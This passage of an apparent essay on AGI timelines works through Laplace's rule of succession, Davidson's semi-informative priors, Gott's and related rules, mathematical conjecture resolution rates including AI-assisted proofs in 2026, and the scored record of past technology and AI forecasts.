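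### The share that ended in a rise

Nobody has counted a representative set of fallow periods, so the answer has to come from samples that each measure something slightly different.

| Sample | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Heninger's plateaus | Progress resumed at any speed | 14 of 18 (78%) |
| Heninger's plateaus | Progress resumed at a clearly much higher rate | At least 2 of 18 (11%) |
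| Grace's trends | Sharp change in the rate of progress at some time | 15 of 38 (39%) |
| Sempere's technologies | Big discontinuity at some time | 12 of 50 (24%) |

The two plateaus in the second row are light intensity before the laser and land speed before jet-propelled cars. AI Impacts gives rates of progress before and after the jump for only some of the series, so there may be other plateaus.

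Heninger's 78% is too high as a general estimate of how often progress resumes after a plateau. Eight of his 11 series came from the investigation of suspected jumps, and a technology that stopped improving early and never recovered would rarely leave a record long enough to include. Some plateaus were also still going when the data ended. Counting them as failures makes the share too low, and dropping them makes it too high.

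The other two samples count technologies rather than fallow periods. A technology that stagnates three times and takes off once counts as having a sudden rise, but only a third of its fallow periods ended in one. The share of fallow periods that end in a rise should therefore be lower than the share of technologies that ever have one. Grace's 39% is also inflated because the sample came from a search for jumps.

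For technologies that someone cared enough about to measure, a reasonable guess is that a period of stagnation has between a one in ten and a one in four chance of ending in a sudden rise, with the lower end more likely. This estimate covers the whole period, however long it lasts. The chance of a sudden rise in the next ten years is smaller, and how much smaller depends on how long the technology has already stagnated.

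## How much years without success should lower a forecast

How much failed years should lower a forecast that a stalled technology will take off, or that a sought invention will appear, depends on what those years show about the hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in the next year given that it has not happened yet. For AGI the count is 71 failed years, from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field of AI, through 2026. This assumes that no existing system counts as AGI, which some people would dispute.

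### Known, unknown and rising hazards

If the forecaster knows the hazard rate and it is constant, years without success should not change the forecast for the next year. Someone who has rolled a fair die thirty times without a six still has a one in six chance of rolling a six next.

If the hazard rate is constant but unknown, each year without success lowers the estimate of it, because failure is evidence that the rate was probably low all along. Suppose an invention has a yearly hazard of either 10% or 1%, and both seem equally likely, so the estimate starts at 5.5%. Twenty years without success would happen 12% of the time at the higher rate and 82% of the time at the lower one. After those twenty years, the probability of the higher rate drops from 50% to about 13%, and the estimated hazard drops to 2.2%.

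When research effort grows quickly, early years without success should lower a forecast only a little. If the amount of research grows by 11% a year for 71 years, the first 40 years contain only 4% of all the research. If every unit of research has the same chance of success, those 40 years of failure provide about as much evidence as the latest five months of failure.

AGI combines the last two cases, since nobody knows its hazard rate and the effort behind it has grown enormously.

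### Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the second case, for somebody who knows nothing about the hazard. He treated every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely for *p*, the unknown chance that a trial succeeds.

1. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. Averaging this over all values of *p* gives ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1).
3. In the same way, the chance of *n* + 1 failures in a row is 1/(n + 2).
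4. Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that the next trial also fails, (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance that it succeeds is 1/(n + 2).

The philosopher Norton recounts how Laplace applied the rule of succession to sunrises. Five thousand years of history contain about 1.8 million sunrises, so the rule gives odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun will rise tomorrow. Philosophers have debated the rule ever since, and Zabell (1989) traces their arguments.

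After *n* failed trials, the chance that the next *k* all fail is the product of their separate chances of failure, which simplifies to (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). With 71 failed years and ten to come, that is 72/82, or 88%. Laplace's rule therefore gives AGI about a 12% chance of arriving by the end of 2036.

The rule behind this figure would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and 91% within ten, as Davidson (2021) points out in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast, so the 1956 forecast is too high. Lowering it also lowers the 2026 forecast, which is derived from it.

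Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines*, a short personal note, doesn't quite accept this. It argues that someone estimating how long a building will stand should use what they know about other buildings, but someone who had never seen a building could reasonably use Laplace's rule, even if the estimate turned out wrong. This is a fair defence of the rule as a last resort, but it doesn't help much with AGI, because forecasters have seen plenty of other research projects.

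### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's method and changes its starting point. He asks the reader to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only a yearly update on the resources going into AI and on whether AGI existed. What should that person believe now? His answer needs four inputs:

1. The first-trial probability is the chance of success assigned to the first trial, before any failure. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
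2. The number of virtual successes sets how quickly repeated failure lowers the estimate. Laplace's rule uses 1.
3. The start date is when failures begin to count.
4. The trial definition fixes what one attempt is, such as a calendar year.

The odd name of the second input comes from a way of reading the formula. Laplace's 1/(n + 2) is what you get by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real record and taking the share of successes. For a first-trial probability of 1/300, add one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures instead. After 71 real failures, the estimated hazard is 1/371. The chance of success in the next ten years is then

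1 − (370/371) · (371/372) · … · (379/380) = 10/380 = 2.6%

If the first trial has a 1/*N* probability of success and the prior has *v* virtual successes, the probability of success on the next trial after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*). Each failure therefore adds 10 to the denominator if *v* is 0.1, but only 0.1 if *v* is 10.

The 71 years without success reduced the estimated hazard by only about a fifth, from 1/300 to 1/371. An initial estimate of 1/2 would have fallen to 1/73. Someone who expected the project to take centuries would not be very surprised by seven decades without success, so a low forecast for AGI has to come mainly from initial pessimism.

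With calendar years as trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300, Davidson gave AGI a 4.2% chance of arriving between the end of 2020 and the end of 2036. The same calculation now gives 2.6% for that deadline, almost entirely because ten years remain instead of sixteen.

### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Davidson estimated it from four reference classes, and he regards all four arguments as fairly weak.

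| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 successes, with a median of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most informative |
| Technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten that could transform society, of which he expected fewer than 0.5 within ten years | Below 1/100 | Weakly informative |
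| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two cases in history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Time taken to settle them | About 1/170 | Least informative |

The first class consists of successes, so its median of 75 years is too short for projects in general. Davidson allows for this in the cautious estimate, which implies a 25% chance of success within a century. The second class is a check on the method, which would be flawed if it predicted a stream of world-changing inventions every decade when applied to every ambitious project under way.

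He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 for the first-trial probability, with 1/300 as his best guess. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives his best guess as 4%, but that is roughly the resulting chance of AGI by 2036. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 means even odds of success within 299 trials, so someone who held this view in 1956 would have expected AGI around 2255.

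Forecasters choosing a first-trial probability today already know that AGI did not arrive in the twentieth century, and that knowledge is hard to set aside. If it leads them to choose a lower probability, they count the same failures twice, once in that choice and again when they update on the years without success.

The table shows the chance of AGI in the ten years to the end of 2036, treating each calendar year as one trial. Each row below the first changes one input.

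| | First-trial probability 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One virtual success, start in 1956 | 5.6% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| Half a virtual success | 3.9% | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| Two virtual successes | 7.0% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Start in 2000 | 7.4% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Start in 1650 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 0.7% |

The answer changes much more along a row than down a column, and in the last column the other inputs hardly matter. Davidson chose 2000 as a start date because computing power comparable to a human brain had become affordable by then, and 1650 because philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols around that time. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to avoid work, would lower the ten-year chance to 0.14%, but this counts a Bronze Age year as much as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological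 progress, all the millennia before 1956 added up to only 139 to 220 trials.

He chose the number of virtual successes by asking which updates looked sensible. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a hundred years pass without success. The estimated hazard falls to 1/1,100 with 0.1 virtual successes, 1/200 with one and 1/110 with ten. The first update seems to him a wild overreaction, since a century of failure had more than a one in three chance of happening even if the 1/100 estimate was right. The last seems to him too small. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, call his approach a solid choice where suitable reference classes exist, but would like a more rigorous argument for the number of virtual successes.

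### The possibility of never

Laplace's rule treats eventual success as certain, because the chance of an endless run of failures shrinks to zero. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a variant that allows for the possibility that success never comes, and Wagenmakers (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, finds such adjustments closer to common sense. Davidson similarly starts with a 10% to 20% chance that AGI is impossible.

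If a forecaster gives some weight to AGI being impossible, being more pessimistic in 1956 can lead to a higher forecast in 2026. Consider a forecaster who gives 20% to "impossible" and 80% to Laplace's rule. Under Laplace's rule, the probability of 71 straight failures was 1 in 72, while impossibility guaranteed them, so by now "impossible" has 95% of the weight and the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 0.6%. If the forecaster instead replaces Laplace's rule with a first-trial probability of 1/100, the probability of 71 failures is 58%, the weight on "impossible" rises only to 30%, and the ten-year chance is 3.9%, about six times as high.

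Davidson used the same kind of updating to combine all his models, so the ones that had given a higher probability to AGI by 2020 lost weight. He also tested the assumption that the hazard is constant from the first year, which is obviously false and makes 1957 the most likely year for AGI. In an alternative model, AGI needs several independent breakthroughs, so the hazard starts near zero, climbs for some decades and then declines slowly. When he held the chance of success in the first century fixed, this model raised the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4% with two breakthroughs and 6.9% with a hundred. The increase depends on not knowing how many breakthroughs remain, and showing that several are still missing would lower the probability.

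### Counting effort instead of years

A year in the 1970s, when few people worked on AI, probably had less chance of producing AGI than a year in the 2020s. Counting researcher-years (one year of work by one researcher) instead of calendar years is a way to account for this, but it can raise the forecast sharply. When Davidson put single researcher-years into Laplace's rule, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 20% to 71%. If research grows 11% a year, the next ten years will contain almost twice as much research as all previous years combined, so the failures so far look like a small sample.

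Davidson prefers to count each 1% increase in total researcher-years as one trial, because each 1% improvement in a technology seems to bring a similar amount of progress and because ideas get harder to find. This definition fits a situation where nobody knows whether AGI needs ten times the work done so far or ten thousand times. If total researcher-years grow at a steady exponential rate, every year contains the same number of trials, and an early decade counts as much as a recent one. The choice between absolute and percentage increases therefore determines how much a forecaster may discount the early failures.

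To fix the first-trial probability for the new unit, he assumed that an ordinary research field grows as American research did from 1930 to 2014, at 4.3% a year. A year of AI research should count as one ordinary year if AI grows at that rate, and as more if it grows faster. His preferred figure for AI, from counts of published papers, is 11% a year, and

ln(1.11) / ln(1.043) = 2.5

so each year of AI research counts as 2.5 ordinary years. Both the 71 past years and the ten future ones get multiplied by 2.5, but the 299 imaginary failures do not. The ten-year chance rises from 2.6% to 5.0%.

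If effort has grown at a constant rate since 1956, assuming a faster rate raises the ten-year chance only up to a limit. As the real trials come to far outnumber the imaginary ones, the first-trial probability stops mattering and the ten-year chance approaches 10/81, or 12%, which is very nearly Laplace's answer. The estimate can exceed 12% only if effort grows faster in the future than it did in the past.

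Davidson's third definition counts each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run. To convert computation into research, he used OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a fixed image-recognition result 44-fold in seven years. That is about 5.5 doublings, and total AI research roughly doubled over the same period, so he counted five doublings of computation as one doubling of research. Each tenfold increase in the largest run's computation then counts as about eleven ordinary years.

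The next table applies Davidson's method to the ten years to 2036. For computation, it assumes for illustration that the largest training run today uses 300 times as much as that of GPT-3, the 2020 model at which his data stop.

| What counts as a trial | First-trial probability 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 5.6% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| 1% more research, growing 11% a year | 8.3% | 5.0% | 2.1% |
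| 1% more research, growing 21% a year | 9.7% | 6.8% | 3.3% |
| 1% more computation, rising 1,000-fold by 2036 | 9.3% | 5.9% | 2.6% |
| 1% more computation, rising a million-fold by 2036 | 17% | 11% | 5.1% |

At the end of 2020, Davidson's central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% when he defined trials by calendar years, 8% by research and 15% by computation. The computation estimate is high partly because he gave half the weight to a recent start date, on the grounds that nobody could have run a brain-sized program before computing became cheap enough. He combined the three definitions, giving them equal initial weights and putting 10% on AGI being impossible, and got 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. His central estimate for AGI by 2100 was 20%.

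Davidson's method leaves out evidence about how close AI is to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near as capable as a person. Five years later, AI agents are completing tasks that take people a week, so the omission may well make the figures too low. They are a starting point that forecasters still have to combine with the trends in price and ability.

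### Rules that need only the length of the wait

Sevilla and Erdil wanted a rule as quick to use as Laplace's that doesn't depend on the unit of time. In their example, two seismologists have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 2/3 chance that the next decade will also be quiet. The other uses ten yearly trials and gets 11/21. Both calculate correctly, but their answers differ because Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of an earthquake, whether that trial lasts ten years or one.

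Cutting the decade into ever smaller pieces makes the answer settle at 1/2. For *T* years without success, the chance of no success in the next *t* years becomes

1 / (1 + t/T)

For AGI, the chance of no success in the next ten years is 1/(1 + 10/71), or 0.877, so the chance of success is 12.3%. Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives 12.2%. The length of a trial makes little difference after a long wait but a large one at the start. Laplace's rule would have put the probability of AGI in the first decade after 1956 at 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly ones. The choice of rule also matters less when there have been successes. Sevilla and Erdil used 14 large Chilean earthquakes since 1906 to forecast the chance of another before 2030, and got 56% from their rule and 60% from Laplace's.

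The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had reached the same formula in 1993 by a different argument. If you come across something at a random moment in its existence, the fraction of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. There is therefore a 50% chance that you are in the middle half of its life, in which case it will last for a further period of between one third and three times its current age. Gott had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and it fell 20 years later, within his range of 2⅔ to 24 years. One successful forecast, reported afterwards, is weak evidence for the method. The same reasoning gives a 50% chance that AGI is between 24 and 213 years away.

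People often call this pattern the Lindy effect. The longer something has lasted, the longer one should expect it to continue. If something has lasted *T*, its chance of lasting beyond a total time *x* is (T/x)ᵃ for some constant *a*. Gott's argument corresponds to *a* = 1. The ten-year chance of AGI would be 23% with *a* = 2 and 6% with *a* = 0.5, so forecasting with the effect requires measuring *a* on comparable cases first.

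Gott's argument fails when the forecaster knows something relevant. Applied to a 90-year-old woman, it gives her a 50% chance of living at least another 90 years. It also requires the observer to arrive at a random moment, but interest in when AGI will arrive has grown with the abilities of AI. If the number of people asking doubles every few years until AGI arrives, most of those who ever ask will do so within one doubling period of its arrival, and Gott's argument would then imply a much shorter wait.

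Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula shares the weaknesses of Laplace's. One year into a project, theirs gives a 50% chance of success within the next year. They recommend it only when the wait so far is long compared with the forecast period and no better information exists. Davidson's cautious reference class is better information, and using it lowers the forecast from 12% to 2.6%.

### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

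Mathematical conjectures provide the best data on sought-after results, because the dates they were posed and settled are usually clear and lists of conjectures include unsolved ones. AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and estimated the share still open after any number of years, using a standard method that accounts for those not yet settled (Bergal 2020, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*). An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted closely, which implies that an open conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being settled each year, the same as Davidson's 1/170.

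Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, had earlier estimated that a conjecture has a 1% chance of being settled each year, using 144 conjectures, of which 60 were settled and 84 open. They were checking a New Scientist article that had used 18 solved problems to give even odds that the computer science problem P versus NP would be solved by 2024. Leaving out unsolved problems makes waits look shorter than they are. With the fuller data, Hisano and Sornette still got 41%, but that is the chance of a solution within 53 years of 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. By 2012, 41 of those years had passed without a solution. At a constant hazard, only the remaining 12 years count, which gives about an 11% chance of a solution by 2024, when the problem was still unsolved.

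If the hazard is constant, a conjecture open for 200 years is as likely to be solved in the next decade as one posed ten years ago. AI Impacts' curve gives both about a 6% chance. The time-invariant rule gives the old conjecture 5% and the new one 50%, so it greatly overestimates the chance for young conjectures, at least famous ones.

The constant hazard may be a coincidence, though. Older open problems should tend to be harder, which would lower the hazard with age, but the growing number of mathematicians would raise it. Hisano and Sornette found that the number of new conjectures grew about 2% a year, roughly in line with world population, and concluded that this growth hides the true distribution of times to proof. Three other curves fitted their data about as well as the exponential.

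Both datasets also depend on which conjectures people remember. Mathematicians may forget an old conjecture that nobody solved, and an easy one solved in three years may never become famous enough to be listed. Hisano and Sornette think many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades are missing. AI Impacts adds that difficulty can make a conjecture notable. Most of these biases make conjectures look harder than they are, so a typical new one probably has a hazard above 0.6%.

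### The proofs of 2026

In May 2026 an internal model at OpenAI (2026) disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that this number could grow only negligibly faster than *n*, as it does for points on a suitable square grid. The model found arrangements in which it grows at least as fast as n^(1+δ) for a fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. Each time the points double, that gives about 1% more pairs than growth in proportion to *n* would, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. The wider problem remains open, because the best upper limit, from 1984, is still much higher.

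Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that related techniques solved other important problems within days, and that on August 1 OpenAI announced ten more advances, including solutions to three further Erdős problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists fields from coding theory to lattice cryptography. On October 18, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture of 1991, which concerns how long a wave can stay sharply focused. *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, explains that the proof also settles two other well-known problems, the Kakeya and Stein restriction conjectures.

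On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers are spread, in 1859. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran several checkers on the proof, and *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that two Lean organizations endorsed it the next day.

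These problems had been open for 80, 35 and 167 years. Those ages are not unusual, because with a half-life of 117 years, 62%, 81% and 37% of conjectures should last that long. It is unusual that all three were resolved within about six months. Counting Kakeya and Stein restriction, that makes five famous conjectures, and at 0.6% a year it would take a list of about 850 of the same standing to produce five resolutions in a year. The lists used by AI Impacts and by Hisano and Sornette were far shorter. This comparison is rough because I picked out the successes. A proper test would take the conjectures still open on one of those lists and count how many were resolved in 2026.

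These problems had also received less work than their years open suggested. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, and he expects language models to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. Eighty years may contain only a few years of serious attempts, and a company can now do that much work in a short time. For one proof, OpenAI prompted the model to divide the work among up to 64 parallel agents.

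This supports measuring trials by effort. A forecaster who had counted years would have given the Riemann hypothesis about a 0.6% chance of being resolved in 2026, and more data on human mathematicians would not have improved that estimate. The hazard rose because of a new kind of effort that was absent from the old record. However, the successes do not show how often the new effort fails. OpenAI found the unit distance result while testing a model on a collection of Erdős problems, and a hazard per attempt would have to include the problems the model did not solve.

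AGI research could go through the same change if AI takes over much of the work. If total research effort on AI, including the work of AI systems, doubled every year until 2036, each of those years would count as about 16 ordinary ones in Davidson's terms. At a first-trial probability of 1/300, the ten-year chance of AGI would rise from 5% to 26%. The calculation would still include the 71 failed years, but the next ten years would contain almost as many trials as those 71 combined.

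## How past technology and AI forecasts turned out

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the forecast date passes, but researchers have checked several hundred published forecasts of other technologies against what happened. They report success rates from 14% to 76%, and much of that range comes from different definitions of success.

### What counts as a correct forecast

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) evaluated about 300 forecasts that each gave a year for some event. They counted a forecast as correct only if the error was at most 30% of the forecast horizon, so an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. According to Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, 38% to 39% of the forecasts for the next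 ten years met this standard, but only 14% of the longer-range forecasts did.

The 76% comes from Kott and Perconti's own study of 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Some of the forecasts came from an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. A forecast was entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had tested a complete working system, put it on sale or used it in the field.

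The same forecast can be correct under one definition and wrong under the other. Suppose someone in 1995 predicted a weapon for 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as correct because the weapon existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because the weapon came 15 years early, and they allow an error of only 30% of the 25-year forecast horizon, or 7.5 years. Figures based on the stricter definition are more relevant to forecasting when AGI will arrive.

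Kott and Perconti were also generous to the forecasters in other ways. Although they removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible if research succeeds" became "will be available", they discarded predictions too vague to assess. They did not estimate how many of the 81 a person with no special knowledge would have got right. They also did not count technologies that nobody had predicted, though they consider such misses just as serious an error.

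### Trends, experts and the length of the forecast

In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) applied the 30% rule to older documents, published between 1964 and 2000, whose forecasts looked at least ten years ahead. The forecasts covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Mullins found 761 that were specific enough to assess and could determine the outcomes of 435. The table leaves out 12 that missed by more than 23 years.

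| Method | Forecasts | Within 30% of the horizon | Event happened at all | Average error in years, if it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a numerical trend | 78 | 49% | 67% | 5.4 |
| Extending a trend described in words | 36 | 42% | 69% | 7.3 |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% | 5.0 |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% | 6.7 |
| Asking experts | 58 | 17% | 33% | 10.1 |

Forecasts from numerical trends succeeded almost three times as often as expert forecasts. This is the most direct evidence available for preferring trends, but the comparison is uneven. All but one of the expert forecasts come from a single 1964 report by the research organization RAND, while about half of the numerical ones are United Nations projections of urban and rural population. The experts may have faced harder questions or been unusually poor forecasters, and one report is too little evidence of how experts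 do in general.

Mullins concludes that every method beat an uninformed guess, which would have succeeded 21% of the time. This does not hold for the experts, who succeeded 17% of the time. The statistical test could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing, and 58 forecasts were too few to show it.

Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. In Mullins's data, experts were worst at both. But those experts were essentially one panel from 1964, so this result weakens the earlier finding without overturning it.

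The two studies also differ on how success changes with the forecast horizon. Success in Mullins's sample was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 37% beyond that. The rule allows an error of three years at ten years and nine years at 30, so these similar rates imply that the typical error in years grew roughly in proportion to the horizon. In the earlier study, success fell at longer horizons even with this allowance. Mullins used documents that the funder, Open Philanthropy, had picked partly for their analytical rigour, which may explain some of the difference.

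Neither study found an overall tendency to predict events too early or too late. Two thirds of the events predicted by the experts in Mullins's sample had not happened, so those predictions had no error in years to average. The events that did happen came, on average, about six years earlier than predicted. Measuring bias only on those events would make the experts look too pessimistic, when most of their predictions were premature or wrong.

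### Information technology and energy costs

Forecasts about information technology have been more accurate than forecasts about physical objects. In the military study, forecasts about sensing, communication, computing and electronic warfare had an average accuracy score of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Forecasts about weapons fired at visible targets scored 0.50. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why.

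A much older set of forecasts shows the same pattern. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. A panel judged fewer than half of the predictions to be good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communications were correct. Albright suggested that computing already had a sustained record of falling costs and rising capability in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend. If so, forecasts should also be more accurate for the parts of AI that have such a record, but there is less reason to expect this for AGI.

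In energy, a 2021 study by Meng and others found that models based on experience curves, another name for Wright's law, had forecast costs better than experts had, according to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*. Beating the experts didn't guarantee an accurate forecast, though, because many published projections have been too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries, as *Clean technology cost projections* notes.

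Experts were more useful in a 2024 study by Sievert and others, which asked them to rate how complex a technology's components were and how much they had to be customized for each site. The researchers used data on older technologies to convert the ratings into a range for the cost reduction per doubling of production. For solar modules, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83% to 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs. This is a reference class forecast in which experts only help to choose the class. Wide ranges are more likely to overlap with actual costs, so the result is better evidence that the error bars were realistic than that the forecasts were precise.

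### Early predictions of human-level AI

Predictions about AI have a worse record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about when AI would arrive. Expert predictions looked no different from non-expert ones, or from predictions that had already failed. Forecasters tended to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were writing, although Sarma and colleagues warn that the dataset is small.

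In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI for 2010, based on his estimates of how many operations per second the brain performs and when computers would match it. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, used similar reasoning to predict AGI in the late 2020s.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* credits this approach with a surprisingly good track record, because the three men's dates look better now than the dates most of their contemporaries would probably have given. That is a low bar, and the evidence is thin. Moravec's first date passed 16 years ago, and the other two forecasts are right only if AGI arrives within about three years. People also remember these forecasts because they have aged well.

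### Surveys, Metaculus and a tournament

Modern forecasts come from larger groups and have clearer definitions, but most of their dates are still decades away. Katja Grace of AI Impacts led the best-known surveys, in which AI researchers estimate when machines will outperform people at every task. The median estimate was 2061 in a survey published in 2017 and 2060 in the 2022 survey, then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys.

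The answers depend heavily on wording. In the 2023 survey, the median date for automating all human labour was 2116, 69 years later than the median for machines outperforming people at every task. A machine that does every task better than people could presumably also do every job, so the two dates should be close. The gap between them is more than five times the shift that made the news.

Metaculus pools the predictions of many volunteers and updates them continuously. In 2020, its median forecast for the arrival of the first general AI system was 2062, and by April 2026 it was 2032, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. Sarma and colleagues give about 2070 and 2033. The site has a strong record on short-term questions, but its AI question has to be settled by checkable criteria, which set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI.

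The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions, and 89 experts on various global risks. For four months they worked in teams and wrote out their reasons. Ordinary scoring was impossible for distant dates, so the organizers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. One question asked for the first publicly known AI system to do four things:

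1. pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test;
2. answer questions well in many fields;
3. solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews;
4. learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in 100 hours of play or less.

The superforecasters' median forecast was 2060 (90% range 2035 to 2120), and the experts' was 2046 (2029 to 2097). Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, adds that the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The few AI specialists who answered gave 9%. All these forecasts date from October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release.

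Some of the superforecasters' answers were inconsistent. In a survey after the tournament, their median chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year was 3.8% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100. The chance of an event can't be lower by a later date, so forecasts this small evidently contain errors as large as the forecasts themselves. Discussion narrowed the superforecasters' disagreement about the date of advanced AI by 38% but widened the AI specialists' disagreement by 35%. The organizers had hoped long argument would reveal which side had better reasons, but on AI it mostly didn't.

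Most of these medians have since moved earlier. Years without AGI should by themselves push the dates later, so forecasters who moved them earlier had seen more progress than they expected and were in effect judging their previous forecasts too late. They could now be overreacting. A few forecasters have moved their medians later, including AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, who shifted from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025.

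### Forecasts that came due in 2025 and 2026

Some of the first AI forecasts that anyone can score are extrapolations of METR's time horizon. Sarma and colleagues repeat two of them from work published in 2025. AI agents would manage week-long projects in the late 2020s if the trend since 2019 continued, or in late 2026 or early 2027 if the recent speed-up lasted. The second forecast was right, since GPT-6 Astra reached a horizon of about 40 hours, or one working week, by November 2026.

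The first error can be calculated from GPT-5's horizon, which was 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Doubling that every seven months gives about 10 hours in November 2026 and 40 hours in January 2028, 14 months later than the 15-month forecast predicted. Three other forecasts described earlier can be compared with this one.

| Forecast | Approach | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-month doubling, from August 2025 | Long-run exponential | 10 hours in November 2026 | 40 hours; too low by a factor of 4 |
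| Cotra, January 2026 | Judgment, starting from the long-run trend | 24 hours at the end of 2026 | 40 hours by November; too low by a factor of at least 1.7 |
| Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026 | S-curve | Levelling off at a little over 3 hours | 40 hours; too low by a factor of more than 10 |
| AI 2027 model, April 2025 | Accelerating curve | 4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2025 | 3 to 4 hours with models released in 2026; months too early |

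Extending the recent trend gave the most accurate forecast. The S-curve gave the least accurate, although it had fitted the data closely. Cotra's judgment was more accurate than the long-run trend but underestimated the speed-up. Farmer and Lafond advise using all the data for older technologies, but for AI since 2025, including the slower early years has made forecasts less accurate. These results cover one measure and one change of pace, and the same speed-up affected all four forecasts, so they amount to much less than four independent tests. METR also changed its set of tasks during the period.

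A large forecast about an arrival has come due as well, far ahead of its deadline. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament, asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a prize of a million dollars. One quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter gave only 30%. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven, so the proof of November 2026 may already have settled the question. (Whether a proof by a mathematician and a model counts as AI solving the problem depends on the exact wording of the question.)

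One common score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and a lower score is better. The optimists score 0.04 and the sceptics 0.49, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving 50% to everything. The timing probably surprised even the optimists. Spreading their 81% over 15 years at a constant hazard gives about a 10% chance of the event in the first year, and the same calculation gives about 2% for the sceptics.

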